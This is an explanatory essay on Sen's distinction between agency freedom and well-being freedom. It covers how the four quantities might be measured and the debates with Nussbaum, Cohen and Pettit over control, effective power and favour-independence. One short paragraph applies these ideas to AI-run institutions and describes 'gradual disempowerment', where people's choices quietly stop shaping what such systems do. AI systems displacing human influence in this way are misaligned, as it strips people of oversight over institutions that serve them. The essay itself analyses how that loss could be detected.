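# Agency freedom and well-being freedom: Sen's distinction, how it has been measured, and its use for tracking human influence over AI-run systems

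## The four quantities Sen distinguished

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives go, and how well institutions serve them, by what people are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced its central idea in 1979 and developed it over the next two decades, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built her own version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the United Nations Development Programme adopted the approach as a broader alternative to measures such as growth in GDP per head.

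A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, having shelter or taking part in community life. A capability is the set of combinations of functionings that the person could achieve and choose among. The definition uses combinations because a person may be able to achieve each of two functionings but not both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a poor single parent in a country without decent social provision. She could hold a job that feeds her family or stay at home and give her children the care they need, but she could not do both. Listing her options separately would therefore overstate her freedom.

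The difference between a functioning and a capability is clearest when two people reach the same state by different routes. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but the person fasting could eat. Sen holds that any sound assessment of the two lives must account for this.

### Why not income, and why not utility

Sen made the case for capability in *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979), a Tanner Lecture on Human Values given at Stanford University on 22 May 1979. He asked what an egalitarian should want to make equal, and tested the leading answers on a single case in which two men must share a fixed sum. One man is disabled and gets half as much utility (pleasure, or the satisfaction of desires) from any given income as the other, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard".

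A utilitarian wants the largest total of utility, and so shifts income towards whoever gains more from the next unit until the two gains are equal. Suppose that utility rises with the square root of income (an illustrative curve, not Sen's own) and that there are 100 units to share. The utilitarian then gives the disabled man 20 and the pleasure-wizard 80, which leaves the disabled man with a quarter of the other's utility. Sen pointed out that the disabled man is doubly disadvantaged, because he gets less utility from the same income and is also given less income. Sen acknowledged that utilitarianism would favour the disabled man if extra income did him more good than it did the other, but objected that the theory does not guarantee this.

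An egalitarian who wants the two men to have equal total utility reverses the shares on the same curve, giving 80 to the disabled man and 20 to the other. John Rawls, whose theory of justice dominated the debate at the time, measured advantage by "primary goods", which include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. On that measure the disabled man gets the same share as everyone else, because his disability doesn't affect his claim.

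Equalizing total utility gives the disabled man extra help only because his utility is low. Sen then supposed that the man is as content as anyone, because he is cheerful by temperament, expects little from life, or believes that heaven will reward him. On the utility view he no longer has a claim to extra help, although he still cannot get about. Sen argued that if people still think he should have help, their reason must lie outside both utility and goods. He located it in what he then called "basic capabilities", meaning a person's ability to do basic things: move about, meet nutritional needs, have clothing and shelter, and take part in the social life of the community.

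Income falls short, on this account, because it is only a means, and people differ greatly in what they can do with the same means. Researchers call whatever causes this difference a conversion factor. A bicycle gives mobility to someone who learned to ride as a child, but little to someone with a physical impairment. It also gives less mobility to a woman where custom forbids women to cycle, and to anyone where the roads are bad. Sen argued against Rawls that such differences are everywhere, not just in a few hard cases, because needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size.

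Utility goes wrong in another way, because it records a person's mental reaction to their circumstances, and people's reactions adjust. In a 1985 passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen listed the beggar, the landless labourer, the overworked servant and the subjugated housewife, who all "tend to come to terms with their respective predicaments". A preference that has shrunk or shifted to fit the options a person has is usually called an adaptive preference. Sen still counts being happy as a functioning in its own right, one among several.

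Unlike income, capabilities come in many kinds with no common unit. Sen conceded in the lecture that combining them into an index was a serious problem and that the weights would depend on the culture. He later answered that people who disagree about weights can still agree on many rankings. If four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health, all four will prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one of health and two of literacy.

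### From well-being to agency

Everything so far concerns how well a person's own life goes. Even in 1979, Sen thought people also made other kinds of claims. He observed that a woman who demands the same pay as the men beside her need not be saying that her well-being is lower than theirs; she may be saying that she does the same work. He then set such claims aside for the rest of the lecture.

Sen returned to what lies beyond well-being in his 1984 Dewey Lectures, which the *Journal of Philosophy* printed in April 1985 as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (Sen 1985). He proposed looking at each person from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and held that neither can subsume the other. By agency he meant a person's pursuit of the goals that he or she values, whatever those goals concern. Sen gave the distinction a chapter in his book *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), and a year later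 *Capability and Well Being* (Sen 1993) offered a more connected account of the whole approach. In that essay he combines the distinction between well-being and agency with the one between achievement and freedom, and names the four results. Bagchi (1999), in *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, quotes this passage and reads it as an attempt to clear up an ambiguity. Critics, among them the philosopher G. A. Cohen, had complained that Sen used "capabilities" sometimes for what people attain and sometimes for what they could attain.

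Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, lays the four concepts out in a grid, and the table below follows hers in substance.

| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | *Well-being achievement*: how well the person's own life is going, judged by her functionings | *Agency achievement*: how far the goals she values and has reason to value have come about, whether or not they benefit her |
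| **Freedom** | *Well-being freedom*: her freedom to achieve things that make her own life go well | *Agency freedom*: her freedom to bring about whatever goals she values and has reason to value |

Well-being achievement is the most familiar of the four, and surveys of health, nutrition, schooling and housing all provide evidence about it. Well-being freedom is another name for capability, meaning the functionings a person could achieve, including those she chooses not to. The number of options is a poor measure of it, because a vote may add much more to a person's life than a tenth brand of washing powder.

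Agency freedom is broader, because the goals need not concern the person's own life. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, uses Sen's term "open conditionality" for this, meaning that agency is not tied to any one type of aim and people may exercise it for themselves, their community or some other group. But Sen wrote that not everything that appeals to a person counts toward her agency freedom, and that assessing her aims may be demanding. This is why the phrase "value and have reason to value" has two parts.

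It is unclear how much the phrase "reason to value" excludes, and readers of Sen disagree. Keleher includes the demise of a person's enemies among the goals whose fulfilment could count as agency achievement. Alkire reads Sen as defining agency to exclude evil, so that his concept cannot help anyone analyse cruelty, theft or oppression. Alkire's reading fits Sen's wording better. It also requires someone to judge which goals qualify, and Sen's definition does not specify who.

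In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen further distinguished two kinds of agency achievement. A person has "realized agency success" when her goals come about, whatever the cause, and "instrumental agency success" when they come about partly through her own efforts. Suppose two countries are in civil war, and I want peace in both but work in the peace process of only one. If both wars end, I have realized success twice and instrumental success once. Keleher objects to counting peace in the other country as my agency achievement, since nothing I did or was had any bearing on it. The objection seems right if "agency" is meant to describe something about the agent. Sen's concept of effective power lies between the two and covers cases where others act on a person's behalf because of what she would have chosen.

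### One person in all four cells

Alkire writes that a person who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter may advance her agency goals but end up tired and anxious, which lowers her well-being. These effects illustrate agency achievement and well-being achievement. To illustrate the two freedoms, suppose that the volunteer has a secure job and her own flat, that her evenings are free, and that the shelter takes anyone who signs up.

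Her agency achievement tonight is high. She wanted the people who came to the door to have a bed and a meal, and her shift helped them get both. Her well-being achievement is lower than on an ordinary evening, because she is worn out and worried about the people she met.

The volunteer's well-being freedom is still high. She could have gone home, eaten and slept, and that option is part of her capability even though she turned it down. By contrast, a cleaner who works the same late hours because one wage does not cover the rent never really had the option to rest. The cleaner may be just as tired and anxious as the volunteer, in which case a survey of sleep and stress would not show the difference in their freedom. The volunteer's agency freedom is also high, because she can get to the shelter, it accepts her help, and no rule forbids her to give it.

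The four can move separately. The changes in the next table are hypothetical, and each starts from the volunteer's situation as just described.

| Change | Well-being achievement | Agency achievement | Well-being freedom | Agency freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses to add a second late shift each week | Falls | Rises | Same | Same |
| A new bus route puts another shelter within reach, and she does not use it | Same | Same | Same | Rises |
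| The city bars volunteers from shelters, and she spends the evenings resting | Rises | Falls | Roughly the same | Falls |
| Her employer imposes a contract with shorter hours at full pay and a ban on outside voluntary work | Rises | Falls | Rises | Falls |

The first row extends Alkire's example to a week. It involves only achievements, and the volunteer remains free to reverse it. In the last row, the contract changes the freedoms themselves, leaving her better able to live well but less able to do what she cares about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the opposite trade, in which someone gives up a promising career to campaign for global justice. The campaigner loses a steady income and has to travel to some of the most insecure places on earth, but still values the freedom to do this work.

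Some of the table's entries are simplified. Taking part in community life is itself a functioning, so a ban on volunteering also reduces the volunteer's well-being freedom, which is why the entry in the third row reads "roughly". She might also lie awake resenting the ban. Sen expected such links. In the Dewey Lectures he wrote that for an integrated person it is likely, "possibly even inevitable", that agency will influence well-being. The distinction still holds because it requires only that the quantities can diverge, as they do in the third row. If the volunteer does sleep better after the ban, it would look like an improvement in a survey that covered only her rest and health.

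Artificial intelligence raises the same problem for whole institutions. An AI-run system is an institution or service in which AI makes or prepares most decisions. People might receive their benefits on time and correct medical treatment from such a system while their choices gradually stopped shaping what it did. A measure of outcomes would not show this loss of influence, which is part of what Jan Kulveit and colleagues called "gradual disempowerment" in 2025.

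## Deciding whether agency needs its own measure

Sen thinks agency can't be measured as one ingredient of well-being, because a person's goals and a person's own good are different things and can move in opposite directions. On his view, survey designers can't just add a few questions about influence to the ones about sleep, diet and income and combine the answers into one total. Nussbaum thinks the terms "capability" and "functioning" already cover everything important in the distinction. Their disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects what a survey has to ask and how its designers should report the answers.

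### Why neither reduces to the other

People knowingly sacrifice their own good for causes they value. This would be impossible if people were better off whenever something they value came about, which is one way to treat agency as part of well-being. On that view, the shelter volunteer is doing well on the nights she wears herself out, because she gets what she wanted.

Another way is to use happiness as a proxy for success in reaching one's goals. Sen's *The Standard of Living* (1985), a pair of Cambridge lectures, argues against this on the grounds that valuing something is a reflective judgement and being happy is not. Someone can say without contradiction that she still values a thing she never got and has learnt to be happy without it, so a happiness score would not reflect her failure to get it.

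Well-being cannot be reduced to agency either. A campaigner may care only about her cause and not about her health, but her health can still be good or bad, and a doctor has reason to attend to it.

In the same lectures Sen offers a test for whether something belongs in an evaluation in its own right, which is to increase it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict improves. He had the standard of living in mind, but the test can also be applied to agency, given a case in which agency changes and the result does not. Keleher supplies one, building on a point Sen made in 2005. A voter intends to vote for Candidate X, and on election day armed supporters of X force her to do so. X gets the same vote, and the voter gets what she wanted. Yet she has not acted as an agent, because the supporters violated what Sen calls the process aspect of freedom, which concerns how a result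 comes about. Keleher grants that the coercion will probably spoil any satisfaction she takes in the vote, so the case doesn't perfectly isolate agency. But even if the coercion didn't bother her, most people would still object to her loss of agency.

Extra agency freedom can reduce someone's well-being freedom, even though people can usually ignore an option they dislike. Suppose an off-duty nurse is on the train home when a passenger in her carriage collapses. She wants people who fall ill to get help, and she can help this passenger, so she has more agency freedom than if she had caught the next train. But her evening will be worse whatever she does. If she helps, she will get home late and shaken, and if she stays in her seat, she will feel guilty. She can no longer have a quiet ride with a clear conscience, so her well-being freedom has fallen.

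Sen made a related point about trivial options in 1992. Keleher's example is that her life would not improve if she had to choose the van, the road and the airport for every letter she sends. Anyone who counts those choices as added freedom overlooks the loss of what Sen calls the option of "leading a peaceful and unbothered life". The nurse also loses that option, but the one she gains is far from trivial, so she ends up with more agency freedom and less well-being freedom.

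In his lectures, Sen describes a simple rule he calls dominance, under which one situation is better than another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. If a survey covers only rest and health, the volunteer's life after the city's ban on shelter volunteers dominates her life before it. If the survey also covers agency, neither life dominates, and someone has to say how much each loss and gain matters. Leaving agency out therefore gives it a weight of zero without anyone having argued for that weight.

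### Goals that a person has reason to value

Sen's phrase "reason to value" excludes some of the goals that people hold, and his remarks on desire help explain why. He imagined that if someone asked why he valued a thing and he triumphantly replied that he desired it, he would earn "a reputation for inscrutability" without answering the question. People normally desire things because they value them, so desire alone doesn't make a goal worth counting. Someone has to examine the reasons for the goal.

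Judgements like this enter even when an analyst tries to keep them out. In a critique of Sen's 1999 book *Development as Freedom*, Gasper and van Staveren (2003) use the philosopher Gerald MacCallum's formula, in which every statement about freedom implies who is free, from what constraint, and to do or be what. They consider a woman who may legally take part in some public activity but has young or infirm relatives to look after. Whether an assessor calls her free depends on how important they think the activity is and whether they see care purely as her own fulfilment or also as a burden.

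Alkire reads Sen as excluding harmful goals from agency. A survey based on that reading can show that people have little agency but miss the cause. Suppose a village headman uses his control of the well to make families vote as he likes. The survey will show that the families have little agency, but it will leave out the headman's power over them.

Some of Sen's examples fit the screen poorly. He discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which Jim must either watch a bandit kill twenty people or kill one of them himself to save the rest. Sen wrote that other people can simply be glad if Jim goes ahead, but Jim has to take seriously his own agency in killing someone. Sen also uses Othello and Lady Macbeth, whose killings are harder to excuse. Alkire observes that murder is an awkward illustration of a concept that covers only what people have reason to value. She concludes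 that this kind of responsibility belongs to the evaluation of a situation and not to agency as such, and leaves it out of her discussion of measures.

There is still a technical reason for screening, because comparison by dominance requires that more of each listed thing is never worse. In a footnote to the Cambridge lectures, Sen warned that "mixed" objects, valued positively in some cases and negatively in others, could seriously compromise the method. Unscreened agency is such an object, since more power is good in a relief worker's hands but terrible in a torturer's. Sen thought analysts could avoid most mixed cases by asking what makes the object valuable, and the words "reason to value" serve that purpose for agency.

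In practice, survey designers have screened goals through their choice of topics. Alkire found in 2008 that most direct measures in use asked about people's control over their own well-being, in areas the designers assumed to matter. This excludes the torturer's goals, but also most goals that concern other people, which were a large part of the reason for having the concept.

It would be better to ask people what they want and what they can bring about, and to apply the screen openly afterwards. Analysts can drop a goal later, but they can't recover answers they never collected. This approach does not help with very young children, who may defiantly see no value in school, or with people whose reasoning is severely impaired. Sen assumes that agents are rational, and Alkire treats extending his account to these groups as unfinished work.

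### Nussbaum's objection and the replies

According to Keleher, Nussbaum accepts that the concepts behind Sen's distinctions are important. But she argued in 2000 against using the distinctions themselves, because she thinks capability and functioning already capture what matters.

In the volunteer's case, being able to show concern for other people is a capability, and helping at the shelter is a functioning. When the city bars volunteers, it takes the capability away, so a complete list of capabilities would cover the loss without a separate entry for agency. Nussbaum has drawn up such a list, with ten central capabilities. They include practical reason (being able to form a conception of the good and plan one's life by it) and control over one's political and material environment.

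Nussbaum's argument works for many cases, including political participation, but less well for goals that are achieved in someone else's life. The volunteer wants the guests at the shelter to eat. She serves the meal, but their being fed is not something she does or is. If the kitchen runs out of food, she is as free to take part as before but has less power to get the guests fed. In Sen's terms, her well-being freedom is much the same, while her agency freedom has fallen. A defender of Nussbaum could stretch "functioning" to include living in a city where the hungry eat. But then any goal would count as a functioning, and analysts would have to separate the functionings that benefit the person from those that don't, which is Sen's distinction again.

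Scholars who discuss the dispute mostly ask whether Nussbaum's version can account for empowerment, meaning people gaining power over their lives. Keleher thinks it can. She reads both versions as defining empowerment as agency plus an expansion of what a person is able to do and be, so on her view Sen and Nussbaum agree on the foundations and differ over how to represent them. In *Empowerment and International Development* (2007), she had already suggested that many of their differences are "more a matter of style than substance", though she admitted this was controversial.

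David Crocker and Ingrid Robeyns disagree. Keleher names both among the scholars who have doubted whether Nussbaum's version can properly account for empowerment. Some of these scholars conclude that it is flawed by comparison with Sen's. Crocker (2009), in *Agency, functioning, and capability*, calls the distinction between agency and well-being fundamental and complains that people often neglect it completely. Robeyns and Crocker (2009) covered the topics in separate parts of their joint account of the approach. Robeyns was the main author of the part on functioning and capability, and Crocker of the part on the nature, value and role of agency.

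For someone designing a survey, much of this is about vocabulary. Whether the freedom to volunteer counts as a capability or as agency freedom, they would ask respondents the same question, "Could you do this if you wanted to?" Sen (1987) addressed a similar dispute in the lecture *Freedom of Choice*. The economist Frank Knight had said that a man who can't afford something lacks power, and that it misuses words to say he lacks freedom. Sen answered that the choice of word may not matter in substance, as long as the thing gets the importance it deserves.

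Other parts of the dispute do change the measure. A designer who follows Nussbaum's list will ask whether people are able to take part in politics or help others, but may never ask whether the things they were working for came about. The list also fixes the topics in advance. Gasper and van Staveren note that Sen has resisted making an explicit list and leaves priorities to be set by public procedures. On his view, people can also have more or less agency over which topics are chosen.

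The largest practical difference is in how an analyst combines the answers. Suppose an index averages ten capabilities, each scored out of 100. If the score for control over one's environment drops from 60 to 20 while four other scores rise by ten points each, the average stays the same, and readers of the index would not see that people had lost most of their control.

This risk depends on the purpose of the exercise. According to *Martha Nussbaum’s Creating Capabilities* (2011), a Crooked Timber review of her book, Nussbaum distinguishes her own use of the approach, as a theory of social justice, from Sen's, as a way of comparing quality of life. A theory of justice can treat each capability as something owed to every citizen, so that a gain in nutrition does not excuse a loss of political control. Comparisons between countries or years create pressure for a single total, in which the gain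 can cancel the loss.

So a survey should score agency separately, even if it doesn't use that name. A survey that used only Nussbaum's terms would meet most of Sen's concerns if it added questions about goals beyond the respondent's own life and reported control over one's environment separately, whereas one that used Sen's terms but averaged everything together would not. Gasper and van Staveren make a similar complaint about Sen's later writing. They argue that once he called every capability a freedom, he no longer highlighted the difference between the value of acting autonomously and the other good things that such action can bring, and that those two "deserve separation".

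### Which purposes call for a record of agency

Every extra measure costs money and tests respondents' patience. Sen described the general problem as a conflict between relevance, which favours capturing a complex idea in full, and usability, which favours leaving complications out. His example was Sir William Petty, who made early estimates of national income in the 1670s. Petty's idea of how people were faring included "the Common Safety" and "each Man's particular Happiness", but he estimated almost nothing but wealth, because he could count it. Sen did not blame him for this. A measurer has to decide when the simpler measure is good enough.

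Sen thinks information about well-being is enough for some purposes, above all for public provision to people in severe deprivation. One reason is moral. A man may care more about a new stand for his football club than about his diabetes, but a council can accept a duty to supply his insulin without accepting one to build the stand. The other reason concerns evidence, and *Freedom of Choice*, the lecture that the figures below come from, illustrates it.

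| Country | GNP per head, 1984 (US dollars) | Life expectancy at birth, 1984 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2,340 | 54 |
| Mexico | 2,040 | 66 |
| Brazil | 1,720 | 64 |
| Sri Lanka | 360 | 70 |
| China | 310 | 69 |

Sen acknowledged that life expectancy measures achievement, not freedom, but he used it as a guide to freedom because nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. The same reasoning applies to escaping hunger or avoidable disease, but not to functionings that only some people want, such as joining a union or standing for office. Low participation in these may mean that people are uninterested or that someone is stopping them.

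Economists could argue about the causes of Sri Lanka's falling death rate without any data on agency. The government introduced free or subsidized food in 1942 and expanded medical services during the same decade, and the death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950. Surjit Bhalla and Paul Glewwe disputed the importance of these policies, arguing that Sri Lanka had not done exceptionally well in the two decades after 1960. Sen replied that they had looked at the wrong period, since the big expansions came earlier and the death rate had already fallen to 8.6 by 1960. Both sides were asking whether public provision kept people alive, and figures on living standards and mortality were the right evidence for that question.

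The same figures don't show who made the decisions. Sri Lanka had elected its governments since independence and China was a one-party state, yet their life expectancies differ by one year. In England and Wales, life expectancy rose by six and a half to seven years in each of the decades 1911–21 and 1941–51, but by only about one to four years in each of the other decades between 1901 and 1960. Sen attributes the larger gains to the wartime distribution of food and medical care. During those wars the government also conscripted men and rationed food, so many people had less choice about where they went and what they ate. An observer could well judge the longer lives worth the lost choice, but would need to know about both.

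A change in who decides is therefore one reason to record agency, and Alkire gives others. Some development programmes aim to increase people's agency for its own sake, and no one can tell whether they have succeeded without measuring it. Researchers also want to know whether poor people who act as agents reduce their own poverty more effectively, which they can't test if a single index combines agency and poverty. Alkire adds that research into how people understand agency, such as what they think is appropriate for women, can start a public discussion that changes those views.

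Whether officials need data on agency as well as well-being depends on the question they want to answer, not on the type of policy. Even for hunger, where well-being data may seem enough, Drèze and Sen (1989), in *Hunger and Public Action*, insist on seeing the public both as "the patient", whose well-being commands attention, and as "the agent", whose actions can transform society. Officials can weigh children to find out whether a relief programme fed a district. To find out whether families could have had a badly placed food depot moved, they also have to ask the families, because the children's weights could be the same either way.

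## Choosing between direct control and effective power

A badly placed food depot could be moved, as the families who use it want, in three ways. The families could carry the sacks to a better site themselves. The relief officer could move the depot because he knows they want him to. Or he could move it because the road to the old site has flooded, without considering the families. The depot ends up in the same place each time, and anyone measuring the families' agency has to decide which of these cases should count.

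Sen distinguished control from effective power in the Dewey Lectures, which Alkire quotes. A person has control when she makes the choices and carries out the procedures herself, whether or not she gets the result she wanted. She has effective power when results match her wishes, whoever does the work, as long as that power is "exercised in line with what we would have chosen and because of it". Families who carry the sacks have direct control. If the officer moves the depot because they want it moved, they have effective power without control. After the flood they have neither, even though they got what they wanted.

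A measure of control leaves out the many things that officials, relatives and agents do on a person's behalf in a modern society. It can also overstate what people can bring about, since control doesn't require success. A farmer who makes every decision about her plot has full control of it even in a year when drought ruins her crop. Only some of the survey questions about control that Alkire reviewed also covered whether people achieved what they intended.

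### Freedom that other people carry out

Sen's broader view grew out of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In 1970 he proved that no rule for doing this consistently can always meet three modest-looking conditions. The rule must work whatever people prefer. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule must choose the one they prefer. And at least two people must each be "decisive" over something in their personal sphere, such as what they read. Critics then asked whether being "decisive" meant that the person makes the choice herself, or that what she would have chosen settles the matter even if she does no choosing. Sen's theorem holds on both readings, but according to the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, Sen went on to defend the second, broader one.

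Sen's main example is an unconscious patient who prefers to avoid a certain treatment. Her doctors think that going without it will reduce her chances of recovery, but they follow her known wishes. The patient controls nothing and may not know there is a decision to make. Sen still thinks the doctors are serving her liberty, and he calls it "inadequate" to see liberty only in terms of who is exercising control. Doctors who considered only her health would have given the treatment, so the example also shows that agency and well-being can conflict.

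Sen makes a similar point about the police. People who do not want to be mugged gain some liberty when officers keep the streets safe, even though the officers exercise the control. Unlike medical treatment, safe streets cannot be provided to each resident separately. He wrote that "many liberties are not separately exercisable", so effective power may have to depend on what all or nearly all members of a group would have chosen.

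Freedom from malaria works the same way. A family can sleep under a net, but it can't drain the marshes or spray a whole district, so it has to rely on public action. Sen holds that a successful eradication programme adds to the family's freedom, because people would choose to live without malaria. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, quotes his 1992 admission that it is often very hard, if not impossible, to give each person "all the levers of control over her own life".

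A survey designer faces much the same choice between realized and instrumental agency success, although these are achievements, not kinds of freedom. The families have realized success even if the depot moved because of the flood, but they have instrumental success only if they helped bring about the move. The patient has instrumental success if she wrote down her wishes before she lost consciousness. She doesn't have it if her sister told the doctors what she would have wanted, although her wishes guided the doctors just as much. Effective power includes both versions of the patient's case and excludes the flood.

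It is also unclear how large a part someone has to play. Begon notes that Crocker and Robeyns use "indirect agency" for people with only a minor role in the causal chain, who may do no more than contact the right officials. A survey designer who wants to count instrumental success would have to decide whether one letter among thousands is enough.

### Cohen's objections

In *Amartya Sen's Unequal World*, a 1994 review of *Inequality Reexamined*, Cohen accused Sen of finding freedom where people's preferences merely happen to be satisfied. As Begon sets out the argument, Cohen sees two values in a person's successful exercise of freedom: the world conforms to her will, and she is the one who makes it do so. It is good for her when the world conforms without her help, but Cohen reserves the term "real freedom" for "genuine control over one's life". On his view, villagers whose malaria disappears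 without their involvement gain better health and perhaps new opportunities, but calling this freedom stretches the word because they did not exercise any freedom in getting rid of the disease.

Some of Sen's wording leaves him open to this charge. Begon quotes him as holding that a person's freedom can grow when something she values occurs "even when the person had nothing to do with the occurrence", and she reads Sen's 1992 idea of "effective freedom" as covering coincidences too. Sen's definition in the Dewey Lectures, however, excludes mere luck, since it requires results to come about because of what people would have chosen.

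Cohen's other objection, from a 1993 essay, was that the word "capability" makes a good life sound too strenuous. Goods do things for people as well as enabling them to do things for themselves. A baby being fed and an adult on a nutrient drip are both nourished without exercising any capability. Cohen coined the word "midfare" for all the states that goods produce in people, between having the goods and getting utility from them. He valued Sen's identification of these states but complained that Sen had named them all after one kind, the states people achieve through their own activity. Cohen called this picture of life "athletic" and said that it "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being".

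Sen answered that "athleticism was never intended" and that words such as "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. He wrote that other people's choices can greatly help someone to live as she would like, and that public policy can expand what she is able to do. But this answer makes the charge from 1994 more pressing, because if Sen counts what other people do for her, he has to explain how her freedom differs from good luck. He can't avoid the problem by counting only what she does herself, since he would then have no reply to the complaint about athleticism.

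### Pettit's defence, step by step

Pettit's solution begins by distinguishing choices from preferences. A choice is something a person does. A preference, as he uses the word, is a disposition to choose, which a person can have without acting on it or even being awake. The unconscious patient makes no choice, but she still has a preference, and the doctors can let it determine her treatment.

Pettit calls a preference decisive when it settles the result in this way. The person must get what she prefers because she prefers it, so that a different preference would have led to a different result. Even routine satisfaction of a preference is not enough. Pettit says early in his paper that he will not try to defend Sen against Cohen's charge about lucky satisfaction, but he later does so for the police example. He assumes that citizens openly share an interest in safe streets, that the police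 act because of that interest, and that citizens would force the police to change if they stopped doing so. In many cities at least one of these assumptions is doubtful. A low rate of muggings would then be welcome, but it would not show that residents had any power over the police.

Someone's preference can be decisive in several ways when other people act for her. They may follow her instructions, or guess her wishes knowing that she will dismiss them if they guess badly. She may also have what Pettit calls virtual control, where nobody consults her preference from day to day but she would step in if the results stopped suiting her. Suppose a café owner has had the same standing order with a bakery for years because she likes the bread. She gives no instructions, but would cancel the order if the bread got worse. In a later essay, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, Pettit (2009) treats the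 difference between active and virtual control as independent of the difference between direct and indirect control. The essay develops Sen's approach in ways Sen had not explicitly discussed, and Pettit presents this point as one that ought to appeal to him.

Virtual control is hard to tell from luck or resignation, because nothing visible happens in any of the three cases. The café owner might have left the order unchanged because no other bakery delivers. A researcher would need to find out what happened the last time the bread was bad, or at least whether the owner could have used another bakery.

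#### Whatever the person prefers

Pettit also requires a decisive preference to be content-independent. If a person prefers A to B and gets A, her preference is decisive only if she would have got B had she preferred B. If getting what one wants were enough for freedom, a prisoner could become free just by forming an adaptive preference to stay in prison.

Sen explicitly accepts this condition. He contrasts his view with standard consumer theory, which values a set of options by the best item in it. On that theory, a shopper who was going to buy rye bread loses nothing if the shop removes every other loaf. Sen thinks she does lose something, because she now gets what she wants only if she happens to want rye.

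Content-independence also explains part of what was wrong when armed men forced a voter to back the candidate she preferred. Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* has a similar case, in which authoritarian guardians order Natasha out of the house on an evening when she would have chosen to go out anyway. Sen says they violated her freedom. She would have had to go out even if she had wanted to stay at home.

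#### Whoever is in a good mood

Content-independence still allows a worrying arrangement in which someone gets whichever option she prefers only because a powerful person is pleased to let her. Pettit therefore adds favour-independence, which requires that her preference prevail without depending on goodwill that someone could withdraw. He says Sen did not explicitly mark this condition, although he thinks Sen's reasoning supports it. The argument parallels the one about the prisoner. If favour were enough for freedom, a servant whose master kept thwarting her could make herself free by learning to flatter him or to hide her plans.

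Pettit's main example is an oil-rich potentate who, perhaps on a whim, spends his fortune on his poorest subjects. He sets up generous food centres, hires excellent teachers from abroad, subsidizes public helicopters and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals. He doesn't mind if people decline any of this, so they get what they prefer either way, and he may be very likely to continue. Pettit still denies that his subjects have the capability to be well fed or educated, because the potentate can stop whenever he likes. In a variation, people can secure the benefits by fawning over him and his family, and Pettit expects most readers to find that repellent.

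Pettit thinks this is a better argument for valuing capability than the one from content-independence. Critics such as the philosopher Richard Arneson can say that the freedom to starve is a luxury not worth having if more people go hungry as a result. They would find it harder to say that it doesn't matter whether people's food depends on one man's whim. Cohen held that a person has access to whatever she actually has, however she came to have it, but Pettit suspects he overlooked cases like the potentate's.

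Pettit doubts that people can have security without the option to refuse, because anyone with the power to stop them opting out presumably also has the power to stop them opting in. Compulsory schooling looks like a counterexample, since a child in a country with strong courts must attend school, but no official can turn her away on a whim. Pettit claims only that his reasoning holds under most plausible assumptions, but this exception is common enough that researchers should check for security and the option to refuse separately.

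Pettit uses the two conditions together to answer the charge of athleticism. Citizens can have decisive preferences without spending their evenings in meetings. A government may respect their wishes because it fears their reaction, because activists they accept as their spokespeople keep up the pressure, or because the rules expose ministers to the effects of their own laws. Pettit admits that this may give people power only "at a very modest level" and as a group.

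### Disagreement over favour and over groups

Sen thanked Pettit for the defence but did not accept that capability requires favour-independence. Sen's reply in the *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy* (2001) compares three situations of a disabled woman, which Mozaffar Qizilbash sets out in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*.

| Her situation | Can she go out when she likes? | Does it depend on goodwill? |
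|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps her | No | No help to depend on |
| Volunteers always help her | Yes | Yes |
| Well-paid staff have to obey her | Yes | No |

Pettit's account belongs to the republican tradition, in which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will. According to Sen, that tradition has to call the woman with volunteers unfree, just like the woman with no help. He thinks this leaves out something important, since only the woman with volunteers can go out. Begon sides with Pettit, at least on public policy. The volunteers may lose interest, and the woman should not have to win their favor to stay mobile.

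Qizilbash suggests that the capability approach could account for the woman's dependence if relying on volunteers harms her self-respect, which Sen counts as a functioning. But that would treat the dependence as a loss of well-being, and it might miss a woman who doesn't mind relying on them. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by recording separately whether she can go out and whether anyone could withdraw the help. Sen's complaint applies to a single verdict of "free" or "unfree", which would group the woman who has volunteers with the woman who has none.

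Group decisions create a different problem for content-independence. If one resident out of ten thousand wants the malaria spraying to stop, it will continue, and letting her preference decide would override everyone else's. The condition therefore has to apply to the group, so the test is whether the spraying would stop if most residents wanted it to.

Begon thinks such control should extend to creating public services as well as using them. She imagines a second potentate, who sets up health care and schools and then hands them to a body he cannot influence. On Pettit's view, she says, his subjects are free because he can no longer take the services away. Begon objects that they had no say in whether to have those services. She wants the affected group to decide, with each member's preference counting equally, and she denies that this wrongs those who lose the vote. Officials who never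 ask anyone treat all citizens as unfit to judge their own interests, including those who would have agreed.

She also limits what a majority may decide. The group should consist of the people affected, decide only what necessarily affects them together, and leave individuals room to run the central parts of their own lives. In her example, a majority may make a vaccine compulsory if it has no side effects, but probably not if it makes half of those who take it infertile. These limits matter for measurement because a town could pass a group test even if the same minority lost every vote. Researchers would need to report the minority's results separately to detect this.

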